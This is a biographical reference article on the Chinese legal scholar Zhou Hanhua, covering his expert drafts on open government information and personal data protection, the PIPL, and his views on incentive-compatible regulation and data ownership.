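# Zhou Hanhua: Chinese scholar of information and data law

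## Who is Zhou Hanhua, and what posts has he held?

Zhou Hanhua (周汉华) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on administrative law, data regulation and internet law. All his known research posts have been at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing. In the early 2000s he led scholars who wrote proposed national rules on citizens' access to government information and on the protection of personal information. The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted rules on access to government information in 2007, and China passed a general law on personal information protection in 2021.

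Zhou Hanhua is easy to confuse with Zhou Hui (周辉), another CASS scholar, and "Zhou of CASS" in English-language coverage can mean either man. Zhou Hui led the team behind the Model AI Law, a scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law first released in August 2023.

CASS dates from May 1977 and has the rank of a ministry under the State Council, according to Wikipedia's *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences*. Its researchers work for the state and have no power to make rules, but they often help to write them. 公法评论's *中国社会科学院法学研究所宪法行政法室及学者简介*, a staff list on a Chinese public-law website, describes the Institute's section for constitutional and administrative law as it stood around the late 1990s. The section had eight researchers, and its members had helped to draft, or had advised on, more than a hundred laws and regulations, including the Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macao and the law under which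 citizens can sue government bodies. Zhou Hanhua, a member of this section, later took on drafting work for the government as his colleagues had for years, though on newer subjects.

### Regulations, laws and expert drafts

The national rules in Zhou Hanhua's two fields differ in legal rank. Laws (法律) come from the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or from its Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets throughout the year and passes most of them. Administrative regulations (行政法规) come from the State Council, which can adopt them without a legislative vote. A regulation may not contradict a law, and the law prevails if it does. Only laws can cover some matters, such as crimes and their punishments.

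The State Council adopted the Regulations on Open Government Information (OGI Regulations) in January 2007, and they took effect on May 1, 2008, according to the *Open Government Information Resource List* (2009), an annotated bibliography by the advocacy group Human Rights in China. The Standing Committee adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which is a law rather than a regulation, on August 20, 2021, and it took effect on November 1 of that year, according to China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021).

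RTI Rating's *The People's Republic of China Ordinance on Openness of Government Information*, an assessment for an international index of access-to-information laws, marks the OGI Regulations down because they do not override secrecy provisions in other laws. An office can therefore withhold a document by citing the state secrets law, which outranks the regulations. In a 2008 article listed in Human Rights in China's bibliography, the Chinese writer A Ji pointed to discrepancies between the two and argued for amending the secrecy rules. The legislature could have settled the matter by passing a disclosure law equal in rank to the state secrets law, which the State Council could not do by regulation.

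An expert draft (专家建议稿) is the full text of a proposed law or regulation that scholars write and offer to officials. It has no legal force and usually contains more than the proposed articles. Zhou Hanhua edited one on government information, published as a book in 2003. Its subtitle lists four parts: the draft, an explanation, the reasons for it and examples of existing legislation.

Some expert drafts are officially commissioned, while others grow out of academic research. In 2003, the State Council Informatization Office, the central office that steered the spread of information technology from 2001 until 2008, commissioned a CASS team to study personal information protection. The team finished its draft in 2005. Zhou Hanhua recalled the commission in *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates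 and analyses Chinese technology policy. Zhang and Ge's *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2019) is a separate draft on the same subject. It came from a Renmin University project under the National Social Science Fund, with the stated purpose "to provide reference for legislation". There was competition even within the Institute of Law. The programme of a Beijing conference, China-EU School of Law's *Personal Data Protection in Times of Big Data* (2017), lists a talk by Sun Xianzhong, director of the Institute's civil law section, on his proposals for a personal information law. Zhou Hanhua spoke on personal data at the same event.

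The government decides which subjects need rules and who will draft them, separately from what scholars write. Many of these decisions appear in the annual legislative plans of the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee. Both plans for 2026 came out on May 11 and covered artificial intelligence. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quoted both. The State Council's plan calls for faster progress on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Under the Standing Committee's plan, the relevant bodies should press ahead with research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review if circumstances allow.

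The officials who write the government's text decide how much of an expert draft to use, from whole articles to nothing. For the OGI Regulations, they used a good deal of the 2003 draft, though not every proposal. Human Rights in China reports that the draft has a reputation as an important reference for the final text, or even its basis. A draft can also stall because the office that asked for it loses its role, which is part of what happened to the personal information draft after 2008. The official project may also move slowly. The State Council had announced that it would work toward an AI law before the Model AI Law appeared, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) noted, and three years later the Standing Committee's plan still had the subject at the research and drafting stage.

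### Career

Zhou Hanhua first appears in an undated staff list from 公法评论. The list cannot be older than July 1997, because it mentions a committee term that ended that month. He was then an associate research fellow (副研究员), equivalent to an associate professor. He held a doctorate in law and had been a visiting scholar at the University of Michigan Law School and the Norwegian Institute of Human Rights. The list omits the university and year of his doctorate and the date he joined the Institute.

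His field was administrative law, which governs what officials may do and how people can challenge them. He was working on government regulation, lawsuits against government bodies, and state compensation, which is payment for harm that officials cause. In its introduction, the section described Zhou Hanhua and a colleague, Zhang Mingjie, as influential administrative lawyers of the young and middle generation. That is an employer's description of its own staff, but it shows that he had some standing before he turned to information law. He also practised part-time as a lawyer, mainly advising international investors on investment and financing.

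By the early 2000s he was directing a task force at the Institute called "Information Society and the Institution of Open Government Information", according to Human Rights in China's note on one of his 2003 books. *Senior Official Credits WTO Accession for Advancing Transparency* (2005), from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), called him head of the drafting team that the State Council had designated for open government measures. The CECC is a US government body that monitors human rights and the rule of law in China. The two titles probably refer to much the same work. The CECC's headline overstates his position by calling him a "senior official", since he was a researcher at an academy.

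China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism, was more cautious. When the final text of the OGI Regulations came out, the group described him as a CASS law professor who had played "a key role" in the drafting. "Professor" may mean that he had by then become a full research fellow (研究员), the top research rank, but English-language writers use the word loosely, and the date of that promotion is unconfirmed. The same year the final text came out, he introduced the subject to foreign readers in a book chapter, *Open Government in China*.

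He was a full research fellow by November 2017, when a programme from the China-EU School of Law also listed him as assistant to the director of the Institute, a junior management post. He gave a keynote speech that day on "an incentive-compatible mechanism for personal data protection". His principle of incentive compatibility is that a data law should give companies their own reasons to protect personal information, besides the threat of punishment. Giusella Finocchiaro of the University of Bologna gave the other keynote, on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was about to take effect.

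Within the next three and a half years he became vice president of the Institute, the title DigiChina used when it interviewed him in June 2021. This is his latest title with a firm date, and his position in 2026 is unconfirmed.

Outside the Institute, his confirmed posts are in the China Law Society (中国法学会), the official national association of the legal profession and legal scholars, which has a separate research society for each branch of law. In November 2017 he was a vice president of two of these, the Internet and Information Law Society and the Administrative Law Society. Whether he still holds either post is unconfirmed. Such posts bring standing among scholars and regular contact with officials, but no formal role in legislation. They are separate from his later vice presidency of the Institute, which has the same English title.

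It is unconfirmed whether Zhou Hanhua has sat on the State Council's Expert Advisory Committee or on any panel advising a ministry or a court. In the 2021 interview, he said the leadership set up a National Informatization Leading Group in 2001 under Premier Zhu Rongji, with the Informatization Office and the Expert Advisory Committee under the State Council. The office later commissioned the CASS team's work on personal information, but he did not say that he sat on the committee, and the research commission is not evidence that he did. The DigiChina interviewers described him as an expert involved in the legislative process that led to the PIPL, but they did not name a post or committee through which he took part.

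### Publications

Zhou Hanhua's main works move from lawsuits against the state to open government, and from there to personal data.

| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s, exact years unconfirmed | *On Judicial Activism in Administrative Litigation* (论行政诉讼中的司法能动性) | The role of judges in suits against government bodies |
| 1990s, exact years unconfirmed | *On Questions of Law in Administrative Litigation* (论行政诉讼中的法律问题) | Legal questions in the same suits |
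| 1990s, exact years unconfirmed | *A Comparison of Foreign State Compensation Systems* (外国国家赔偿制度比较) | Payment for harm that officials cause |
| 2003 | *Open Government in China: Practice and Exploration* (我国政务公开的实践与探索), as editor | How open Chinese government was before the OGI Regulations |
| 2003 | *Experts' Suggested Draft of the Regulations on Open Government Information* (政府信息公开条例专家建议稿), as editor | Proposed national rules, with reasons |
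| 2006 | Three-volume series by the CASS team | Research on personal information protection |
| 2007 | *Open Government in China*, a chapter in Ann Florini's *The Right to Know* | Chinese practice, its causes and its problems |
| 2018 | Paper on incentive compatibility | The design of a personal information law |

Zhou Hanhua's works of the 1990s deal with whether courts can review officials' decisions and whether the state must pay for harm officials cause. His books of 2003 deal with what citizens can find out about their government. This was still administrative law, but it brought him into contact with the officials in charge of computerising the state. He told DigiChina that government offices held a large share of the country's information, so spreading the use of information technology depended partly on getting them to open and share it.

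The same reasoning led him to personal data. Government files contain many details about individuals, and he said that opening the files made it crucial to protect those people's information. Internet companies later came to hold personal data on a huge scale, and by the time of the 2018 paper he was focusing on them. He asked how a law can get a business to do more than the minimum needed to avoid a penalty, a question close to his early research on government regulation.

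## What did he contribute to China's rules on open government?

Zhou Hanhua led the scholars who wrote the expert draft of the Open Government Information (OGI) Regulations. Officials then worked on the text for about five years before the State Council adopted it. The final text kept several of the scholars' ideas, including a right to see and correct government records about oneself. It did not make disclosure the general rule, a principle the State Council added only in 2019.

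### Why China needed the rules

In the early 2000s, people in China had no general right to ask the government for a document. Zhou Hanhua described the results in *Digitalization of Government Affairs and Its Problems in China* (2002), a paper Nagoya University published in Japanese. Chinese scholars at the time commonly estimated that government departments held about 80 percent of the country's useful information. Most of the departments' more than 3,000 databases were closed to the public. Even documents that were not secret generally stayed closed for 30 years once they entered the state archives.

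One of his examples came from Jiangxi province, where a Communist Party magazine published a handbook in 2000 on reducing the charges that farmers had to pay. The handbook collected the Party's own rural policies, and 12,000 copies sold in about two weeks, mostly to farmers. In August the authorities stopped the sale and ordered a recall. Officials traced the buyers to their villages, and by the end of the month more than 11,000 copies were in a warehouse awaiting destruction. Tang Liang's 2005 Japanese-language study, *情報公開の推進過程*, suggests a likely motive. The central government had capped charges on farmers at 5 percent of income, and many local authorities hid the cap so that they could collect more.

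Local governments could lack information too. More than 100 counties in Shanxi province spent nearly a year seeking approval for power plants before they learned that the regional grid had no room for the plants, according to China Daily's *Party: Public expects transparent government* (2004).

Starting in the 1990s, government offices were told to post their procedures, fees and decisions as part of campaigns for "open government affairs" (政务公开). Zhou Hanhua thought this was useful but not enough, because each office chose what to post and citizens could do nothing if it posted too little. In his 2002 paper, he called for a disclosure law with a right to request records.

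### The expert draft

The fullest account of the draft is in *中国の情報公開制度*, a 2007 article in Japanese by Lü Yanbin, a member of the same CASS group. The group began studying the subject in 1999. In 2001 the State Council Informatization Office commissioned it to write a draft, with Zhou Hanhua in charge. The office consulted other experts and then prepared its own version based on the scholars' text. Kim and O'Brien (2021), in *Understanding Experimentation and Implementation*, write that the group assembled later, in May 2002, and sent its draft to the State Council three months after that. Lü's date for the commission is probably more reliable because he worked in the group.

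Human Rights in China also lists Mo Yuchuan of Renmin University among the primary drafters of the Regulations.

The group had to decide whether to propose a law or a regulation. A law would have carried more weight against the secrecy rules, and some legislators wanted one. According to Lü, the scholars recommended starting with a regulation because it would be quicker to pass, courts could still apply it, the State Council could use it to direct its own offices, and the experience would help in writing a better law later. Lü still thought this was the right choice in 2007, since even the regulation had taken about five years.

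Cities adopted open government rules before the central government did. Guangzhou's rules, in force from January 2003, were the first in China to state a "right to know". The SARS epidemic that spring added to the pressure for national rules. *China's Pioneering Foray Into Open Government* (Horsley, 2003) recounts that the central government was slow to share information about the disease and changed course only after criticism at home and abroad. Many observers then expected national rules within months. *Shanghai Advances the Cause of Open Government Information in China* (Horsley, 2004) reports that the State Council instead waited to see how the local rules worked.

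Shanghai received 8,799 requests for government records in 2004 and 12,465 in 2005, by Lü's count, and about 80 percent of its answers released all or part of the record. In a 2006 survey that Lü helped to conduct, most officials said the threat of lawsuits was one reason the system worked better there than elsewhere.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The Informatization Office commissions the expert draft |
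| January 1, 2003 | Guangzhou's rules take effect |
| May 1, 2004 | Shanghai's rules take effect |
| January 17, 2007 | The State Council adopts the OGI Regulations |
| April 5, 2007 | Premier Wen Jiabao signs them |
| April 24, 2007 | The government publishes the text |
| May 1, 2008 | The OGI Regulations take effect |
| May 15, 2019 | The revised OGI Regulations take effect |

### How the OGI Regulations work

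The rules bind administrative offices from central ministries to townships, as well as bodies such as hospitals and public utilities. They do not cover legislatures or courts.

The State Council's *People's Republic of China Ordinance on Openness of Government Information* (2007, English version) requires government offices to publish some information without waiting for a request, normally within 20 working days. This includes anything that affects people's "vital interests" or that needs to be widely known. The ordinance also lists what each level of government must publish, including budgets, fees, emergency plans, food and drug inspections, and compensation for people who lose land or homes to development.

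People have to request everything else. Liu (2011) reports an early case in *Approaching Democracy Through Transparency*. In 2008, Zhao Zhengjun asked the Zhengzhou price bureau for the financial statements of the company that heated the city's homes.

Applicants must make such a request in writing, on paper or electronically, and include their name, contact details, a description of the information and the format they prefer. The office can charge only for costs such as searching, copying and postage. It has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15. If it refuses, it must give its reasons. If only part of a record is exempt, it must release the rest.

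The three specific exemptions are state secrets, commercial secrets and personal privacy. An office can release commercial secrets or private information if the company or person concerned agrees, or if withholding it could seriously harm the public interest. A separate article forbids any release that endangers national, public or economic security, or "social stability".

When a record may contain a company's secrets, the office must ask the company, and the time this takes does not count toward the deadline. On October 17, 2008, the bureau refused Zhao's request, saying the accounts contained commercial secrets.

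An applicant can complain to a higher office, seek an administrative review or sue. Zhao sued, and in March 2009 a district court overturned the refusal, holding that a company's objection was not enough to justify it. Liu doubted that the ruling would change much, because Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier decisions and this one came from the lowest level. It is unconfirmed whether Zhao received the accounts.

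### What survived of the scholars' proposals

The first two proposals in this table come from the expert draft, as Lü describes it. The others are from Zhou Hanhua's 2002 paper.

| Proposal | Outcome in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Pass a regulation first and a law later | Regulation adopted; no law yet |
| Let people see and correct records about themselves | Adopted, in Article 25 |
| Give the public a right to request records | Adopted, but tied to the applicant's needs |
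| Charge no more than cost | Adopted |
| Set up a high-level office to coordinate disclosure | The State Council's General Office took the role |
| Reform the secrecy and archives laws | Not done; both laws stayed in force |

The group made its proposal on personal records because employees could not read their own personnel files, and patients in disputes with hospitals had trouble getting their medical records. China had no personal information law at the time, and the group was soon drafting one as well.

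Officials also argued over what to keep closed. One suggestion was to exempt "work secrets" (工作秘密), a loose term for anything officials learn on the job that is not a state secret but they consider unsuitable for release. Scholars and some officials objected that an office could put almost any document under that heading, and the drafters left it out. A consultation draft of June 2006 had six exemptions, including internal deliberations and information that could disrupt an investigation. The final text kept three. Lü thought this was worse, although it looks more open, because it did not protect some material that offices had good reason to withhold. He also feared that the vague words "social stability" would give offices too much discretion.

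### The missing presumption of disclosure

Many access laws treat a record as open unless a listed exemption applies. This presumption matters most for documents that are on neither the list of things to publish nor the list of exemptions, because without it officials have more room to refuse requests for them.

The 2007 text had no presumption of disclosure, although the Guangzhou and Shanghai rules both did. The national draft that officials had sent to the State Council by January 2005 also had one, according to a press report that Tang cites. Horsley (2007), in *China Adopts First Nationwide Open Government Information Regulations*, wrote that the 2007 text seemed, overall, to favour non-disclosure. She pointed out that officials could be punished for releasing information they should not have, and that people could request records only for the needs of their "production, livelihood,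 scientific research, etc." The text also omitted the "right to know" found in many local rules.

It is unclear when the presumption was removed from the draft. The State Council approved the Regulations "in principle" in January 2007 but did not publish them until April, reportedly because officials had to revise the draft to address concerns raised during approval. The presumption may have been removed in those months or in the two years before.

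In an interview that China Media Project translated the day after publication, Zhou Hanhua told a Beijing newspaper that the Regulations centred on "protecting the citizen's right to know". Zhang Qiong, a vice minister in the State Council's legal office, had also said that they were meant to safeguard that right. Both men were describing an aim, but an applicant in court would have to rely on the text of the Regulations.

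When a reporter asked whether officials would now have to answer journalists' questions, Zhou Hanhua replied that the right to interview was different from the right to know, and that the Regulations gave the media no special rights. He added that a government would be wrong to think a single press conference counted as disclosure, and called it regrettable that the text did not make this clear.

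David Bandurski of China Media Project thought the regret was about the position of journalists, since Zhou Hanhua had told the group in 2006 that the rules would apply to "anyone". It may have been about press conferences instead. Lü also complained that year that an office could hold a press conference and claim to have done its duty, even though people would struggle to find the information afterwards.

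Journalists faced a real risk in either case. In 2006, Ma Cheng, a reporter in Shanghai, tried to sue the city's planning authorities under the local rules after they refused him information, and the attempt ended his career in journalism.

### His case for openness

In 2002, Zhou Hanhua argued for open government mainly on economic grounds. He compared government information to money in a bank, which creates wealth only when it circulates. He also expected openness to make administration more efficient and corruption harder. He warned that officials who lost other sources of improper income would start selling information.

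He thought the secrecy rules had to change as well. Officials were supposed to mark secret documents with a level of secrecy, but under a Supreme People's Court interpretation of 2000, a person could be guilty of passing state secrets abroad even if the document had no mark. Releasing an unmarked document was therefore risky, because it could later turn out to be secret.

China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 helped his cause. In a 2005 interview quoted by the CECC, he said that Chinese citizens had become "more conscious about their own rights", especially since China joined, because the WTO had promoted openness and transparency. He said it had also made officials more willing to accept openness. The WTO required China to publish its trade-related measures, which is much narrower than a general right to request records. In 2002, he had already insisted that China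 needed a disclosure law for its own reasons.

The history mostly supports him on that. Kim and O'Brien trace the policy to 1988, when the Party leader Zhao Ziyang promoted openness as a way for the public to monitor corrupt local officials. Many of those officials resisted it from the start. The WTO gave reformers another argument and a deadline, but by then they had been trying to open up local government for more than a decade.

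His chapter in Ann Florini's *The Right to Know* (2007) covered openness in village government and lawmaking, as well as government computerisation. He wrote it while the Regulations were still being prepared, so it does not assess the final text.

### The 2019 revision

*Update on China's Open Government Information Regulations* (2010) reports that demand for records after 2008 was higher than expected, but that many courts were unsure how to handle the new lawsuits and wanted guidance from the Supreme People's Court. By 2017, officials and experts were working on amendments, according to Caixin Global's *China's Economic Transition Requires Open Government* (2017).

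The State Council issued the revised Regulations in April 2019. Article 5 makes disclosure the norm and non-disclosure the exception, a presumption that critics had found missing in 2007. The revision also dropped the wording that tied requests to the applicant's needs. The statement of purpose still does not mention the right to know.

Government offices must now publish fifteen kinds of information without being asked, including penalty decisions and the results of civil service recruitment, according to *政府信息公开条例修订实务解读*, a summary by the Chinese law firm Guantao. They must also regularly review what they withhold. Some changes favour the offices, which had complained about people who repeatedly filed the same requests. Offices may now refuse to release internal deliberations and enforcement files, two categories similar to those in the 2006 consultation draft.

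China still has no independent body to hear appeals, a gap that Horsley criticised in 2007 and RTI Rating in 2020. It is unconfirmed whether Zhou Hanhua worked or commented on the revision.

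## What became of his 2005 draft of a personal information law?

The 2005 draft never became a bill. The project lost momentum around 2008, narrower rules filled part of the gap, and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 works quite differently from the scholars' draft. Zhou's thinking changed too. His draft would have required companies to register or get a permit before collecting personal data, but in his later work he asks how to make companies want to protect it.

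### The commission

The State Council Informatization Office commissioned the CASS team in 2003, partly because of its plans to open government files. Zhou Hanhua told DigiChina that the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive had also put pressure on China to legislate. The directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The legal scholar Ge Hong (2009) writes in *中国における個人情報保護に関する立法の動向* that Chinese leaders also wanted more outsourced work from abroad, such as data entry for Japanese companies, and thought the industry needed a data law.

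The team translated the personal information laws of 18 countries. It finished its draft in 2005 and published it the next year with a report explaining its choices. In June 2006 the Institute of Law held a conference for Chinese officials, foreign experts and companies including Microsoft, Visa and Intel. Many participants welcomed the project, according to the second part of Ge's study, but the companies worried that heavy regulation would hinder their business.

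### What the draft proposed

The draft had six chapters. Like European laws, it covered both government bodies and private organisations, whereas the United States had separate laws for particular industries.

On paper, the draft was stricter on private organisations than on government bodies. A company whose main business was handling personal data, or that handled it for profit, needed a permit. All others had to register before collecting data, with no exemptions. They also had to collect data by proper means and for a specific purpose, and tell people that purpose when collecting data from them directly. Government bodies had to register too, but nobody would review their registrations, and they didn't have to tell people why they were collecting the data.

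The team argued that officials were in fact under tighter control, because general administrative law already bound them. Ge disagreed and thought this assumed that officials do no wrong. Ge also expected the permit system to create so much paperwork that the regulator would have little time to pursue abuses.

That regulator would have had offices at every level from the State Council down to the county. It could inspect companies, seize property, freeze assets, impose fines and order companies to destroy files. Against a government body, it could order a correction and discipline the officials responsible. It would also hear complaints from people who had been refused access to their records by a government body. A committee made up of at least one-third outside experts would decide these complaints where local conditions allowed. Ge thought the powers over companies went too far in a country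 where officials often violated people's rights while enforcing the law.

Under the draft, people could ask any organisation to show them their data, correct it or stop using it, and could sue if it refused. Ge considered the right to see government records the best part of the draft. These records included the personal file (档案) that the state kept on each citizen, which could note class background, relatives abroad and an employer's opinions. The OGI Regulations later opened only some records, such as those on tax, social security and health care. The draft set no such limit, though the team avoided calling directly for reform of the files.

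The draft also avoided political problems by leaving out rules on sensitive data and an exemption for journalists. European law gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data on religion, political opinions and union membership. The team feared that copying this list could conflict with the Communist Party's leading role under the constitution, while a list without political and religious data would invite foreign criticism. They left out the exemption for journalists partly because they thought foreign rules on press freedom would not fit China.

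### Why it stalled

*Law on personal info 'next year'* (Zhu, August 2007) reported that work on a law was under way. It described a woman who began getting calls from decorating companies after she bought an apartment. The developer had sold her details, along with those of some 500 other buyers, for about 800 yuan a copy.

A year later, Chinese media reported that a draft had gone to the State Council. The columnist Chang Ping, in a piece that Bandurski (2008) translated, noted that similar reports had appeared since 2003 and asked why a law that nobody publicly opposed was taking so long. The draft in the 2008 reports included an exception for the press that the CASS text lacked, so officials may already have been working from a different version.

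The law did not come. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for 2008 to 2013 left the subject for further study.

Zhou Hanhua gave DigiChina two reasons why the draft stalled. In the 2008 restructuring, the work passed from the Informatization Office to a ministry bureau with less drive. Also, before about 2010, technologies such as cloud computing and big data were too new to cause the privacy problems they did later.

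The first reason fits the dates well. The second is only partly convincing, because people were already complaining. In a 2006 survey of 4,003 people, 91.8 percent were worried about leaks and 74 percent wanted stronger legislation (Xinhua, *90% worry privacy divulged*, 2006). A newspaper and a website ran the survey, so it may have attracted people with a grievance. Still, the trade in personal data was serious enough for the legislature to make it a crime in 2009. The harm later grew in scale, and so did public anger. In 2016 a student named Xu Yuyu died after fraudsters used her personal information to steal her tuition money.

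Ge suggests two further reasons. The privacy framework that China and other Asia-Pacific economies approved in 2004 set no deadline for legislation, so China faced little outside pressure. A right to see and correct one's records could also clash with the political system. Zhou Hanhua did not mention this problem in the interview, but the team's caution about personal files suggests it mattered.

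Meanwhile, China passed rules on parts of the subject.

| Year | Rule | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Criminal Law amendment | Sale or theft of personal data, with up to three years in prison |
| 2012 | NPC Standing Committee decision | Personal information online |
| 2013 | Regulation on the credit industry | Credit records |
| 2013 | Revised consumer protection law | Data that businesses collect from consumers |
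| 2017 | Cybersecurity Law takes effect | Data held by network operators |
| 2020 | Civil Code | Personal information as a matter of civil law |

Zhou Hanhua thought these rules were either limited to one sector or too general to enforce. In March 2019, the legislature's spokesman also said that China still needed a specific law (Zhang, 2020, *Draft civil code emphasizes personality rights*).

### How much of it reached the PIPL

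The legislature released its first official draft of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in October 2020. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) concludes that technology and law had changed too much by then for the 2005 text to be useful, and that little of it is visible in the PIPL.

The permit system supports this view, because the official text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Personal Information Protection (Draft)*, imposes no general duty to register or get a permit. A company may handle data with the person's consent or on another legal ground, such as needing the data to carry out a contract, and must then run its own safeguards. The final law works the same way.

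The official draft also differed clearly from the CASS draft on sensitive data. It gave the subject a separate section and defined such data by the harm a leak could do. Its examples included religious belief, health, bank accounts and a person's movements, but not political opinions or union membership. This approach avoided the problem that had made the CASS team leave the subject out.

The rules on transfers abroad show more continuity. The 2005 draft let the regulator stop private transfers if they affected national security or if the destination lacked adequate protection. Some of the researchers wanted this power to respond to Europe's restrictions. The PIPL goes much further by requiring companies to meet a legal condition, such as passing a security assessment or signing an approved contract, before they send data abroad. It also allows China to retaliate against countries that discriminate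 against it over data protection, which is close to what those researchers wanted.

DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020) is therefore right about most of the detail when it finds that the official text largely followed mainstream international practice. The broad plan of the 2005 draft did survive, with one law for government and business and rights to see and correct one's data. But those features are common around the world, and the officials could have taken them from Europe without consulting the CASS draft.

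### Incentive compatibility

Zhou Hanhua set out his later approach in a 2018 paper, *探索激励相容的个人数据治理之道* ("Exploring an incentive-compatible way to govern personal data"). Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if people who follow their own interests do what the rule-maker wants.

He accepts that a data law needs penalties. He told DigiChina that misuse of data, like pollution, can do permanent damage, so regulation has to keep pace with growth. But if the law is too rigid, companies will find ways around it or give up chances to grow. He wants them to see data protection as part of their reputation and development.

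He also doesn't think users can protect their data by refusing consent. In *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020), he argued that data processing had become so complex that people might just click "agree" every time. More consent procedures, he argued, would raise companies' costs and slow the flow of data without giving people real control. He still wanted the law to guarantee individual rights to access, correct and delete data, but proposed that it only encourage the right to move one's data to another company and leave out the "right to be forgotten" for now.

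For regulators, this means setting what a company must achieve and leaving it some choice of method. They must also identify the companies that need closer control. He gave three examples from the drafts of the PIPL.

Companies must audit their own compliance, but they can choose when to do so and what to focus on. If the regulator finds improper or very risky activity, it can demand more, including an audit by an outside firm.

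Similarly, the law specifies when a company must carry out a risk assessment, for example before it handles sensitive data or sends data abroad, and what the assessment must cover, but not how to do it.

The legislature added the gatekeeper clause in the second draft. It requires large platforms on which other businesses operate to set up an independent body to supervise their data protection and to publish regular reports. Zhou pointed out that the platforms have much discretion in how they do this. The reports let the public compare a platform's promises with its record, which gives the platform a reason to protect its reputation.

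Companies could use this freedom to do as little as possible. Zhang Jihong (2018), in *大数据时代个人信息保护行业自律的困境与出路*, found that industry self-regulation suffered from low participation, poor execution and a lack of effective penalties, and concluded that it was necessary but not sufficient. Jing Lijia (2022), in *个人信息保护合规的体系构建*, warned that companies could abuse compliance programmes, and proposed that auditors check the general plan, then its specific parts, and finally what staff actually do. Caixin called for the opposite emphasis in a 2020 headline, *Data Protection Law Should Put Citizens Ahead of Business*.

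Zhou Hanhua's evidence that the principle worked well in practice is thin. He cited Alibaba, some of whose procedures had been adopted into national standards, but Alibaba could afford good systems that many smaller companies could not. A large company that helps write the standards may also write them to suit itself.

He gives a better answer in the 2020 paper, which adds incentives to individual rights and public enforcement. A regulator should be able to punish a company for breaking its duties without proof of harm, and the individual should not have to bring the case. This would answer much of the objection if enforcement works. But he told DigiChina that Chinese enforcement agencies often lacked resources and ability, and in 2023 he wrote that the gatekeeper system still had no proper standards or means of implementation.

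### A "China model" and data localization

Zhou Hanhua had earlier argued that China's approach should differ from both the European and American approaches. By 2021 he was more cautious, telling DigiChina that he could not say for sure that a "China model" existed. China had its own arrangements for enforcement and data transfers abroad, but much of the draft PIPL followed global trends, and he thought a completely separate model was impossible.

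He was defensive about data localization, the requirement that companies store data inside the country. The PIPL imposes this on operators of critical infrastructure and on companies that handle more than a set amount of personal data. He blamed a lack of trust between countries and said others did much the same. The EU had struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States, and the US government had pressed Chinese companies such as TikTok to keep American users' data in America. He proposed an international agreement on data flows as a solution.

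The TikTok comparison is fair, but the European one is weaker, since the EU had ended a transfer arrangement without ordering companies to store data in Europe. He also did not address the practical complaints. In its comments on the second draft, the US-China Business Council (2021) asked the legislature to drop the storage rule, arguing that the amount of data was a poor measure of risk and that the rule would make networks less secure. The council represents more than 240 companies, which had an obvious interest in a looser law. Watanabe's academic study *中国のデータガバナンス* (2022) raised a different concern, that national security would probably take priority over individual rights across much of China's data law.

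### The conflict with the Civil Code

The Civil Code of 2020 deals with personal information alongside privacy, as part of "personality rights" such as the rights to one's name, image and reputation. Zhou Hanhua thought this was a mistake. In his 2020 paper, written shortly before the Code passed, he argued that control over personal information was a new public-law right, which people could use against the government as well as companies.

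His main complaint was that the draft Code imposed duties on "any organisation or individual", although everyone gathers information about other people in ordinary life. On a literal reading, someone who meets a stranger, decides that he is a hypocrite and tells a friend has collected and passed on personal information without consent. Data laws avoid this by regulating organisations that process data systematically. He also objected that the Code listed names and images separately from personal information, even though both are examples of it.

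He wanted the PIPL to set the main rules and the Code to deal only with compensation. Since the Code was almost finished, he proposed as a fallback that the PIPL should prevail where the two conflicted.

The draft Code had treated collecting and processing data as separate activities, and the final text combined them, as Zhou had urged. But it replaced "controller", the term he preferred, with "processor". The PIPL gives people a right to know about and decide on the use of their data, but its statement of purpose refers to "rights and interests" rather than the distinct right of control he had proposed. He told DigiChina that other mismatches remained. For example, the Code protects "private information" while the PIPL protects "sensitive personal information", and the two categories overlap but are not the same.

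### Should anyone own data?

As data became more valuable, many Chinese scholars proposed giving companies, individuals or both a property right in it. Zhou Hanhua argued against this in *数据确权的误区* (2023), or "Mistakes in assigning data rights". He thought ownership would neither protect data better nor get more people to use it.

The first half of his argument relies on a distinction that the American scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, nobody can take something unless the owner agrees to a price. A liability rule lets someone take it and afterwards pay compensation set by a court or another outsider. Property rules suit farmland, which has clear boundaries and a known holder, but data usually has neither, and many companies may use the same data at once. A self-driving car produces at least a terabyte of data an hour and still needs data from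 others to drive safely. If every user had to bargain with every possible owner, the cost would be enormous, so he concluded that only a liability rule could work.

He added that Chinese law already gave data stronger protection than this. Stealing it can be a crime, and courts treat copying a rival's data as unfair competition. Between 2016 and mid-2021, courts in Zhejiang province ruled on ten civil disputes over data and found unfair competition in nine.

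Zhou's claim that data could only have liability-rule protection is in some tension with his statement that the consent requirement for personal data was equivalent to a property rule. If consent works for personal data, stronger control is possible in principle. His case against ownership is more convincing as a claim that ownership would add little to existing law.

The second half is about the use of data and draws on the American scholar Michael Heller's "tragedy of the anticommons", in which something goes to waste because too many people can each block its use. Most Chinese proposals would create this situation by splitting rights in the same data between users and companies. Zhou cited the EU, which considered a property right for data producers in 2017 and dropped it after wide opposition, including from industry. He also discussed China's data exchanges, the first of which opened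 in Guiyang in 2015 and whose trade had been disappointing. Supporters of data ownership blamed unclear rights, but Zhou thought the problem was that the exchanges sold data separated from the business that made it useful.

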